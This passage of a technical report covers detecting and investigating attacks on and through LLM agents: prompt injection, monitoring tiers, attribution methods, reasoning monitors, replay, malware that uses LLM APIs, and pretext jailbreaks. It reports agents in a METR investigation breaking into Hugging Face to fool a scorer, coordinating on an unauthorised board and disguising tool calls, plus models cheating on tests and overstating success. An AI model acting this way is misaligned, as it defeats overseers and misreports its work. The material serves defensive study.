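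| After the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 85.5 | 200 | about 285 | 30% |

With the detector alone, an analyst would open more than a hundred alerts for each real attack. Harmless requests outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than true ones. On a test set that was half attacks, 99 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be real. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, which is still 200 times the rate here, one of their own detectors with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one.

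Uber's detector raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but that test is too small to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.1 per cent, which would produce the same result about one time in twenty. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 11,000 false alerts.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool result or per task. Tasks in Uber's benchmark average 28.5 tool calls. If a classifier checks each result separately with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent, about a quarter of harmless tasks of that length will trigger at least one alarm.

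The 30 per cent in the table also assumes that the two checks make errors independently, so that the second discards 98 per cent of the false alerts, as it would for harmless requests in general. But the first detector has already wrongly flagged these 9,999 requests, and the same odd wording may also trigger the second. If the second check kept 30 per cent of them, about 3,085 alerts would remain and fewer than 3 per cent would be real.

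Similar detectors share mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues compared the alarms that AlignmentCheck raised with each of its two models and found a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models would agree somewhat anyway because both are often right, but if their mistakes were independent, their measured error rates would give a kappa of at most about 0.5. The safest course is to test the second check on alerts that the first detector raised.

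Anthropic did this for its two-stage classifier. The quick first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the slower second stage cut that to 0.4 per cent, keeping about one false alarm in 21. In a small set of real cases where the agent had overstepped, the second stage kept about 89 per cent of the correct alarms. The table's assumption about false alarms in the second check is therefore only somewhat optimistic.

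### Inspecting in tiers

These figures support running cheap checks on every request and expensive checks only on the requests they flag. Uber's full investigation cost 2.9 cents per task. At that price, investigating all one million requests would cost $29,000 a day, while investigating only the 10,094 alerts would cost about $290. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert that remains after investigation, 285 alerts would take 24 hours of work, or a full day for three people. Reviewing all 10,094 alerts would take more than 100 people a full day.

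The office assistant could have four tiers:

1. Rules examine every tool call. They let low-risk actions through, such as reading the employee's own calendar, and send high-risk ones straight to the third tier.
2. A classifier screens tool outputs, and baselines check the arguments and the number of calls.
3. A second LLM compares flagged requests with what the employee asked for.
4. An analyst reviews what remains.

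Each filter also misses real attacks. In the worked example, five of the 100 escape the detector, and the second check wrongly dismisses nine or ten more. When Li and colleagues removed the quick first tier from Uber's detector and investigated everything, detection on their benchmark rose from 67 to 80.5 per cent. The change also produced two false alarms and raised the average time from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. Anthropic's second stage raised the share of missed oversteps from 6.6 to 17 per cent, though this is based on only 52 cases. On 1,000 synthetic cases of data theft, the share missed rose from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

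An early tier should therefore lean towards flagging, and a low score shouldn't exempt a dangerous action from review. Sending a file to a new address is rare enough that the second LLM can examine every instance. Beyond such obvious cases, how to divide a monitoring budget is unsettled, and *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) lists it among the field's open gaps.

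### Blocking, pausing or alerting

Blocking stops the harm, but each false alarm can keep the user from finishing a task. Microsoft offers blocking for agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom assistants. Before each tool call, the platform sends the details to an outside monitor. If the monitor rejects the call, the agent stops and notifies the user.

When an action is refused, Anthropic's coding agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, which makes a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent tolerable. The agent hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This limit also catches some slow attacks, because repeated attempts count towards it even if each one fails.

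Pausing for approval relies on people paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, Anthropic's users approve 97 per cent of such requests in ordinary work. The office assistant should probably pause only for rare, irreversible actions, and show the recipient and the attachment when it does.

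An alert delays nobody, but an analyst has to get to it in time, so it suits actions that the company can undo. Of the alerts that Uber's analysts reviewed, 34 per cent were real problems and 17 per cent were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly the company's own security testing. Giving the detector the test schedule would prevent many of the alerts about harmless activity.

Blocking or pausing an action also requires a decision within a time limit. Microsoft gives the outside monitor one second to answer and, in its original description of the feature, lets the agent proceed if no answer arrives. Even the quick check in Uber's detector averaged 2.3 seconds for a whole task, so an LLM used as the monitor could easily miss the deadline. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, administrators can now choose whether a late answer allows or blocks the action.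 For the invoice, blocking is the better choice, but then an outage at the monitoring company stops the assistant from using its tools.

The company should also check that its security team receives alerts about blocked actions. Microsoft warns that if an administrator hasn't connected a particular Microsoft 365 component, its Defender product still blocks suspicious actions but shows no alerts for them. The assistant would refuse to send the invoice, but nobody would learn that someone had tried to steal it.

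## Explaining why the model took an action

Even if the alert about the outgoing invoice was real and the investigator has the full trace, they still have to work out which text in the context made the assistant look for the file, because the fix depends on it. The company might need to delete one email, clear a note from the assistant's memory, or rewrite a system instruction that was too loose.

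### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest form of context attribution compares how likely the action was with a passage present and with it missing. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, write the score of a passage *X* for an action *Y* in a context *C* as:

score(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the log-probability of a whole tool call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model takes the altered context followed by the recorded tool call as input and returns the probability of each token in the call, without generating anything new.

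The table applies the formula to the second model call, where the assistant first departed from what the employee wanted by asking to search for the invoice. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Passage removed | Probability of the file search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Email 4, from the supplier | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| The employee's prompt | 0.60 | 0.29 |
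| Email 2, about parking | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Email 4 stands out. CausalArmor runs this comparison whenever an agent proposes a high-risk action, and intervenes if any outside passage scores higher than the user's request. It divides each score by the number of tokens in the tool call, because longer calls can produce larger differences.

The measure fails when two passages can each cause the action on their own. Suppose the attacker had put the same instruction in emails 4 and 5. Removing only email 4 lowers the probability from 0.80 to just 0.78, because email 5 can still cause the action, and removing only email 5 has the same effect. Both malicious emails therefore score 0.03, the same as the email about parking, even though removing both would lower the probability to 0.02.

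In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) hid the same malicious instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words, then used an attribution method to identify the five most influential passages. Only 17 per cent of those passages were malicious.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, avoids this problem. It adds the passages in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the probability. Adding email 4 before email 5 raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.78, a gain of 0.76. Adding it after email 5 raises the probability by only 0.02. The average is 0.39, and email 5 has the same average, so both stand out.

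The drawback is the number of combinations. The second call in the sample trace had nine items in its context, so an investigator could test all 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A context of 200 passages has 2²⁰⁰ combinations, so the investigator would have to test a sample.

### TracLLM and AttnTrace

TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups:

1. It divides the context into a few equal groups. To find the top five of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25.
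2. It scores each group for its effect on the output and keeps the best five.
3. It halves those groups and scores again, until each group is a single passage. In this example that takes six rounds.

TracLLM scores each group of passages by removing it, by using it as the only context, and by estimating its Shapley value through sampling, then keeps the highest of the three scores. The Shapley estimate averages only the largest fifth of the gains, because a passage that matters only in combination with another adds nothing when it is added before the other, and including those uninformative orders would lower its score.

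*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead, as Sightline does. It runs the recorded prompt and output through a model and measures how strongly the output draws on each passage. Averaging the weights of all the tokens in a passage works less well, because most tokens add only noise and because attention spreads out when several passages contribute to the same output. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens with the highest weights in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, so that such passages appear together less often.

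The next table gives results from the AttnTrace paper for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, running on data-centre graphics processors. One test hid an instruction five times in a long document. The other planted five false documents for an application that retrieved 50 passages per question. Each method returned five passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious passages that the method returned. The two are equal in the second test.

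| Method | Hidden instructions: precision / recall | Time | False documents: precision and recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 s | 0.27 | 27 s |
| Use one passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 s | 0.77 | 2 s |
| Sampled Shapley value | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 s | 0.75 | 146 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 s | 0.80 | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 s | 0.95 | 8 s |

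Recall in the first test could hardly reach 1, because each method could name only five passages and an instruction that crossed the boundary between two passages made both count as malicious.

Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM on hidden instructions in a hundredth of the time, because every planted instruction worked by itself. The single-passage test is much less effective when passages work only together. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested such pairs on GPT-4o-mini, where it found 14 per cent of the malicious passages and TracLLM found 95 per cent. In a similar test, AttnTrace matched TracLLM's recall in 21 seconds instead of 389. An investigator could reasonably start with the single-passage test, which takes four seconds, and move to a slower method if nothing stands out.

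All these methods return five passages even when the context contains no attack, so they only rank passages, and someone else must decide whether any are malicious. Most of the tests also concerned wrong answers rather than harmful actions. One exception used a health-records agent with three poisoned entries among the 50 it retrieved from memory. TracLLM found at least 98 per cent of the poisoned entries, and removing the five entries it ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 74–93 per cent to 7 per cent or less.

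Asking the model to cite its own sources takes less computation but is easier for an attacker to manipulate. With GPT-4o, precision on one set of false documents fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when the documents also included an instruction not to cite them, similar to the one in the EchoLeak email.

### Attribution without access to the model

Most companies can't run these methods on the model that took the action. The removal score needs the probability of a fixed output under a changed context, which Kim and colleagues say commercial APIs typically don't provide. AttnTrace needs attention weights, so the investigator must have the model itself.

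TracLLM can fall back on a method that needs only ordinary outputs. It generates a new output from part of the context and measures how closely the wording matches the recorded output. The alternative is to use a small open model in place of the closed one, as Sightline can. Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to explain wrong answers from GPT-5 and found 92 per cent of the malicious passages. Removing the five passages identified this way cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to zero.

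CausalArmor uses the same approach for agents, with a 12-billion-parameter stand-in model scoring the actions of Gemini 3 Pro. In a simulated shop where the attacker could adapt to the conversation, the attack success rate fell from 89 to 4 per cent, while the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 74 to 71 per cent. Stand-ins with fewer than about 8 billion parameters missed more attacks. The tested models are now old, and a stand-in can reveal only how a text influences the stand-in itself, so a small one might miss an instruction subtle enough to work only on a current frontier model.

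CausalArmor does well with a measure that did badly in the TracLLM tests, probably partly because of the size of its passages. It treats each tool result as one passage, so removing a result removes every copy of an instruction inside it. In the office assistant, all five emails arrive as one tool result, which would score high even if two of them were malicious. The investigator would then have to look inside that result. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) uses these two steps in a similar case, where an email told an agent to send a customer's address data to an outsider. It first identified the tool result that contained the email, then the sentence with the injected instruction.

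A more recent system, *AgentTracer* (2026), traces attacks from an agent's execution logs. On 100 attack chains averaging four tool calls, it found the point of injection in 94 per cent of cases, more than five published tracing methods and two general-purpose agents that read the logs directly. The invoice theft, with three tool calls, is about as long as these chains, but an attack that waits in memory for four days involves much more unrelated activity.

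### Influence and permission

Even a correct attribution doesn't show that anything went wrong. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the invoice to the supplier's new accountant, whose address was in that morning's email. The email would then strongly influence the outgoing message, as it should.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this with 24 sets of matched cases. In one set, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the transfer is the same whether the user or a banking tool supplies the account number. They computed a score like CausalArmor's for each version, since the original code wasn't available. Moving such information from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 sets, with both scoring models. On average, this shifted the score more than changing the recipient to someone the user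 hadn't authorised.

The cases were constructed. Unauthorised transfers still looked worse overall, so the score does contain evidence of attacks. But an investigator who finds that email 4 drove the file search has to compare that finding with the employee's request and with the delegation record, if the company keeps one.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the application stores this reasoning, the investigator may find a sentence like "The supplier has asked for the invoice, so I should find the file." The stored reasoning is the quickest explanation to obtain, though some providers return only a summary.

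In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI evaluated how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. According to Sisodia, they ran 13 evaluations of three kinds. The first kind changed the model's environment and tested whether a monitor could detect the resulting change in behaviour from the reasoning. The second looked for a valid route to the answer in the reasoning. The third tested whether the monitor could tell that the output had a certain property, such as being a program written to cheat its tests.

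The score multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In nearly every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those given only its actions. Longer reasoning was generally more informative, and asking follow-up questions helped. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not noticeably reduce the score at the scale of 2025's leading models, though training has changed a great deal since.

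The evaluation that alters the environment is the closest to the investigator's problem, because it could include adding a hidden instruction and checking whether the reasoning reveals it. A high score means that a reader can usually detect the behaviour, but the reasoning may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the reasons that actually produced the action. For example, the assistant might mention the supplier's request but omit a memory entry without which it would not have acted.

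Some evidence suggests that written reasoning at least affects what the model does next. When CausalArmor detects an attack, it cleans the suspect text and blanks out the reasoning that followed it. Without the second step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent picking up the malicious plan again from its own earlier reasoning. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims between the model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, depending on where it appeared. Both results suggest that a plan written into the reasoning can persist after its source is gone.

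Attribution can also mislead if the investigator removes email 4 but leaves in the model's reasoning, "I should find the file". The file search will still look likely, so the email will get a low score. It is safer to score the reasoning and the tool call together as one output.

The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes using simple monitoring of models' written reasoning to catalogue cases in which they cheated on its tests. METR also concluded from this reasoning that the models knew their users didn't want them to cheat, which a log of their actions, including the cheating, would not have shown.

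### Probes of internal activations

A model also produces evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small program trained to extract particular information from them.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, built an early example of probes for whole statements, which they called propositional probes. According to Sisodia, the method has three stages. One set of probes recognises names, countries and occupations at each position in the text. An algorithm then identifies which of them the model has linked. The last stage assembles statements such as "Greg works as a nurse".

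The researchers scored the probe's output against the correct set of statements by dividing the number of statements in both sets by the number in either. If a text contains four facts and the probe returns three of them plus one mistake, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, with scores within 10 per cent of those from prompting the model for the same facts. Under prompt injection, the probes gave a more accurate account of the text than the model's own answers did, so the injection had changed the model's answers more than its internal representation of the text.

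If that held for the office assistant, a probe might show that the model had correctly registered the delivery date that its summary misreported. But the facts a model has registered don't explain why it searched for a file. The published probes covered only a few kinds of fact, and Sisodia's comparison classes them as research. Probes also need the model's activations, so only the provider could run them on a closed model.

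### Replaying the decision

Attribution and written reasoning both suggest a possible cause of the action. Replay tests that possibility by rerunning the agent from the moment of the decision with one thing changed, and it requires only ordinary access to the same model.

Reading a finished trace is a poor way to find out why an agent acted. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) notes that the best LLM judges identified the responsible step only about 14 per cent of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. For example, a judge may blame the step that sent a file, although the agent had decided to send it at an earlier step.

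Shah's tool restarts the run from each step many times and measures how often the bad outcome follows. Suppose the assistant sends the invoice in 70 per cent of runs restarted from the second model call and in 98 per cent of runs restarted from the third. Restarting from the first call would also give about 70 per cent, because it repeats the second call as well. The tool therefore looks for the latest step where rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. In this example, that is the second call, where the assistant chose to look for the invoice.

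The repetition is necessary because the same request can produce different responses. Responses on a shared service can vary even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the hardware is processing together. Shah tested the tool only on synthetic cases with known answers, and it doesn't cover calls to tools with real side effects. For example, carelessly replaying the invoice theft could send the invoice again.

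Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show that runs restored from snapshots can agree with one another yet differ from the original. They saved snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored them, using a fixed program in place of a model. When the simulated tools failed 5 per cent of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and at a 20 per cent failure rate it differed in 20. Five restored copies always agreed with one another. The differences arose because the snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool would fail, and saving that position removed them all.

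An investigator can check whether replays are reliable by replaying the recorded run unchanged and comparing it with the original run. The comparison should cover individual steps, because in this test the final results matched even where the steps differed. Comparing the replays only with each other would not have revealed these differences, because the replays agreed perfectly.

### Investigating the invoice theft

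These methods can be combined into a procedure. If the theft may still be going on, the company should first switch off the mail-sending tool.

1. Reconstruct the timeline. Work backwards from the outgoing email, using the system and delegation records as well as the trace, to the first step that departed from the employee's request. Here that is the file search.
2. Attribute that step. Score the nine items in the context with an open stand-in model, singly and in combination, and read any stored reasoning. Suppose both point to email 4.
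3. Replay the second model call unchanged, 20 times, with simulated tools that return the recorded results. If the assistant rarely searches for the invoice, the replay is missing something that mattered.
4. Replace email 4 with a harmless email of similar length and run the call another 20 times. A replacement is better than a gap, because deleting the email also shortens the context.
5. Contain the attack. Use the email's hash to find and delete other copies, remove any memory notes written in traces that contain it, and end the sessions that read it, since their reasoning may still hold the plan.
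6. Repair the control that failed, for example by adding a rule on recipients, and run the same replay against the repaired application.

If the assistant searches for the invoice in 16 of the 20 unchanged runs and in none of the 20 runs where email 4 was replaced, that is strong evidence that email 4 caused the search. The assistant might still sometimes search without the email, since a true rate as high as 14 per cent could produce no searches in 20 runs. If the number of runs with a search fell only from 16 to 11, the difference could easily be chance, and the investigator would need more runs.

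A replay works only if the company recorded the full context, settings and model version at the time. If the provider has since withdrawn that version, a replay on its successor tests a different model.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

A much larger incident shows how much outsiders can learn from good records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

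They had two main sources. One was a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a message board they had set up without permission. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

The records showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, used the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators could also trace how instructions spread. One agent acted as an organiser, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026, website edition) adds that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

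The agents' reasoning was most useful for explaining their motive. An early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, relayed OpenAI's initial account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The transcripts and messages suggested a different motive. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check. A record of network connections could have shown the break-in, but not the false belief behind it.

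In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made some tool calls appear as different commands from the ones that ran. All the cases METR saw were small in scale, but they mean a transcript needs checking against records the agent can't alter.

The volume of transcripts added uncertainty because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The program that sorted the messages had particular trouble distinguishing attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. The datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps in their graphs. They never found out why many agents stopped at the same time early on July 12. They also mistook "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a project stage, and learned only on their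 third visit that it was an agent's name.

A motive inferred from transcripts remains unproven, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, until someone changes the history and reruns the agent. Nobody could restore 1,200 agents, their shared systems and another company's servers for such a test. More realistically, investigators could restore one agent at the moment it found the board, replace the messages with harmless ones, and see how often it still looked for a way into Hugging Face.

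The terms of access also limited what outsiders could check. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own reconstruction. OpenAI hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR did not verify that account. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

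## Detecting attackers who use LLM services themselves

The company could investigate the invoice theft using its own records. But when attackers use an LLM service themselves, the provider has some of the evidence and the victim has the rest. The victim may not run any LLM application, and each may be unaware of what evidence the other has.

### SesameOp

SesameOp is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Microsoft's incident responders discovered it in July 2025 while investigating attackers who had been inside a network for several months. In an analysis published that November, they concluded that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

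Many backdoors receive commands from a server that the attacker controls, which defenders can identify and block. The SesameOp backdoor instead received them through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI agents, which also stored messages. The attacker left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor collected it, ran it on the infected computer and posted the encrypted result to the same account, all without using a model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that any web service could be abused in this way (*OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*).

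On the victim's network, SesameOp's traffic looked like ordinary encrypted connections to OpenAI. Capturing the traffic on the machine before it was encrypted, as AgentSight does on Linux, would have exposed the API key and the calls, but the commands inside the calls were separately encrypted. Microsoft's team found SesameOp through evidence on the machine itself, by searching for Visual Studio programming utilities that had loaded unusual files.

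OpenAI could see the key, the account and the API calls. A classifier that screens prompts would not have detected the backdoor, because no prompt reached a model. The backdoor also deleted each command after collecting it, so OpenAI would have needed logs of past calls as well as the account's current contents. The backdoor labelled its stored items with the infected computer's name, in an encoding that anyone can reverse, which could have helped OpenAI find victims.

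Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and an account that the attackers had probably used. The backdoor contained its key, which presumably linked Microsoft's evidence to OpenAI's. The review also confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls and had never used a model. Disabling the key closed this channel but did not clean the victim's network, where the attackers had also installed other programs for running commands.

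Microsoft recommends these checks, among others:

- Review firewall and web server logs often, and know which systems are exposed to the internet.
- Set the firewall and proxy at the network's edge to limit connections to unauthorised services.
- Run endpoint detection and response (EDR) in a mode that blocks malicious files as well as reporting them.
- Turn on tamper protection, so that an intruder can't easily disable the security software.
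- List every program that connects to OpenAI's API, with the number of machines and days involved.

Only the last check has anything to do with AI. That is reasonable, since SesameOp was conventional malware with an unusual relay.

### Malware that queries a model while running

Some malware queries an LLM while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes the first such malware the group had found. The February and May 2026 editions added HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY.

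| Malware | What it asks a model for | Where it sends the request | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A disguised version of its own code | Gemini API | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to gather documents and system details | Hugging Face API | A Russian state-backed group used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Help in finding passwords and other secrets | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Seen in operations |
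| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts another program | Gemini API | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap on an Android phone's screen | Gemini API | No copies found on Google Play |

Security software often recognises malware by the contents of its files, which works less well when a model writes part of the code afresh. The malware HONESTCUE runs its generated code in memory and leaves no file of that code on disk. But defenders can also exploit malware's dependence on a model. An analyst who obtains a copy of PROMPTFLUX can extract its API key and prompt, and the model provider can then disable the key and search for the same prompt in other accounts.

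Attackers' prompts are harder to find when they look innocent. The HONESTCUE malware prompts an LLM for a short program that downloads a file and starts it, which a software installer might also do. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this prompt is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know about the malware. The evidence of an attack is in the connection between the programming question the provider receives and the program that starts on the victim's computer.

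Disabling a key may also stop an attack only briefly. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key while it is running, a capability they planned in case the provider found the old one.

### A campaign that Anthropic detected from account activity

In other attacks, the attacker's traffic to and from the model never crosses the victim's network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools and used it to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

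The model calls went from the attackers' systems to Anthropic, so a victim might have seen scans, stolen logins and copied data, but would have found no connection to an AI service. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate alone, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked.

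Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, and says that the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection. Several patterns in the accounts helped investigators understand it:

- At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second.
- Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was sorting stolen material and not explaining things to a person.
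- People stepped in for a few minutes at a time, mainly to approve the next stage, between hours of work by the model. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

These patterns are good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence of crime, because an engineer who leaves a coding agent to search a large codebase might produce the same rates and rhythm. Investigators also needed to know the targets and the content of the requests.

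Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. The transcripts needed checking because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A provider that counted every success reported in a transcript would overstate the damage. Only the victim's records can confirm whether an intruder got in.

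An account's history can reveal malicious intent that isn't apparent from a single prompt. In one of the 2025 cases, an attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and was refused, then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and received useful help. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the same questions from a real competitor would be harmless. The earlier refusal is therefore important evidence for distinguishing the attacker from a competitor.

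Attackers also reveal details of their operations to LLM services by mistake. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. This disclosure helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

### How well providers detect misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The paper scores each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for actual or possible harm.

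GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Counting techniques would therefore have been a poor way to find the most dangerous group. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because of how it chained the techniques together with little human help. Anthropic is developing signals to detect this, including autonomous work over many steps and the model deciding where to go next in a network.

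The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and understood well enough to classify, so it can't show what share of attackers go unnoticed.

More recent cases have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose activity matches that of the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Lists of known malicious files therefore go out of date quickly, but the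 repeated rebuilding leaves a distinctive history in the provider's records.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Anthropic did publish technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Martin also quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it.

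### Stolen keys and shared accounts

A provider attributes activity to the account behind the API key, but an attacker may have stolen the key. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. His software rotated among them so that his requests mixed with those of the keys' owners. In another case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks.

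The owner of a stolen key can also help detect its misuse. If the provider's usage page shows calls that don't appear in the owner's application traces, someone else may have the key. A large theft will also show up in the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud charges. A careful thief who adds 2 per cent to a busy company's usage would be much harder to notice. The provider can't simply disable a stolen key without warning, because that would also stop the owner's application.

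Relay services combine many accounts behind one address, which can mask any single user's pattern of activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure these services use. That might identify the relay, but it wouldn't show which of its customers sent a particular prompt.

Some intruders set up their own access to AI services inside a victim's cloud account. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google's September 2026 research in which an intruder got in with an exposed access token, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware. The account's audit log would normally record such changes. An alert on newly enabled AI services would create little work, since most companies rarely enable one.

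According to CyberInsider, another attacker in the same research used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. A security team that reviewed its cloud audit log once a day could easily have discovered it only afterwards.

### What each observer can see

The table covers the case where the program calling the model runs on the victim's machine, as in SesameOp. "Victim" means someone who can examine that machine. "Network operator" means someone who carries its traffic but can't decrypt it, such as an internet provider or the company's own network team.

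| Evidence | Victim | Network operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Yes, with connection logs | Usually the service's name or address | Yes, for calls that reach its own service |
| Process that made the call | Yes, with EDR | No | No, apart from what the program reports about itself |
| API key | Only from the malware or from traffic captured before encryption | No | Yes |
| Prompt content | Same as for the key | No | Yes, if it keeps the text, though the attacker may have encrypted it |
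| Account history | No, unless the key is the victim's own | No | Yes |
| Effect on the machine | Yes, with system records | Only resulting traffic, such as a large upload | Only what the attacker sends back |

The victim and the provider hold nearly all the evidence, and the API key is the easiest way to connect their records. If the malware's key isn't available, they can try matching records by call time and the victim's outgoing network address. This is less certain, because thousands of employees may share one address. Privacy law and contracts can limit what either side may share.

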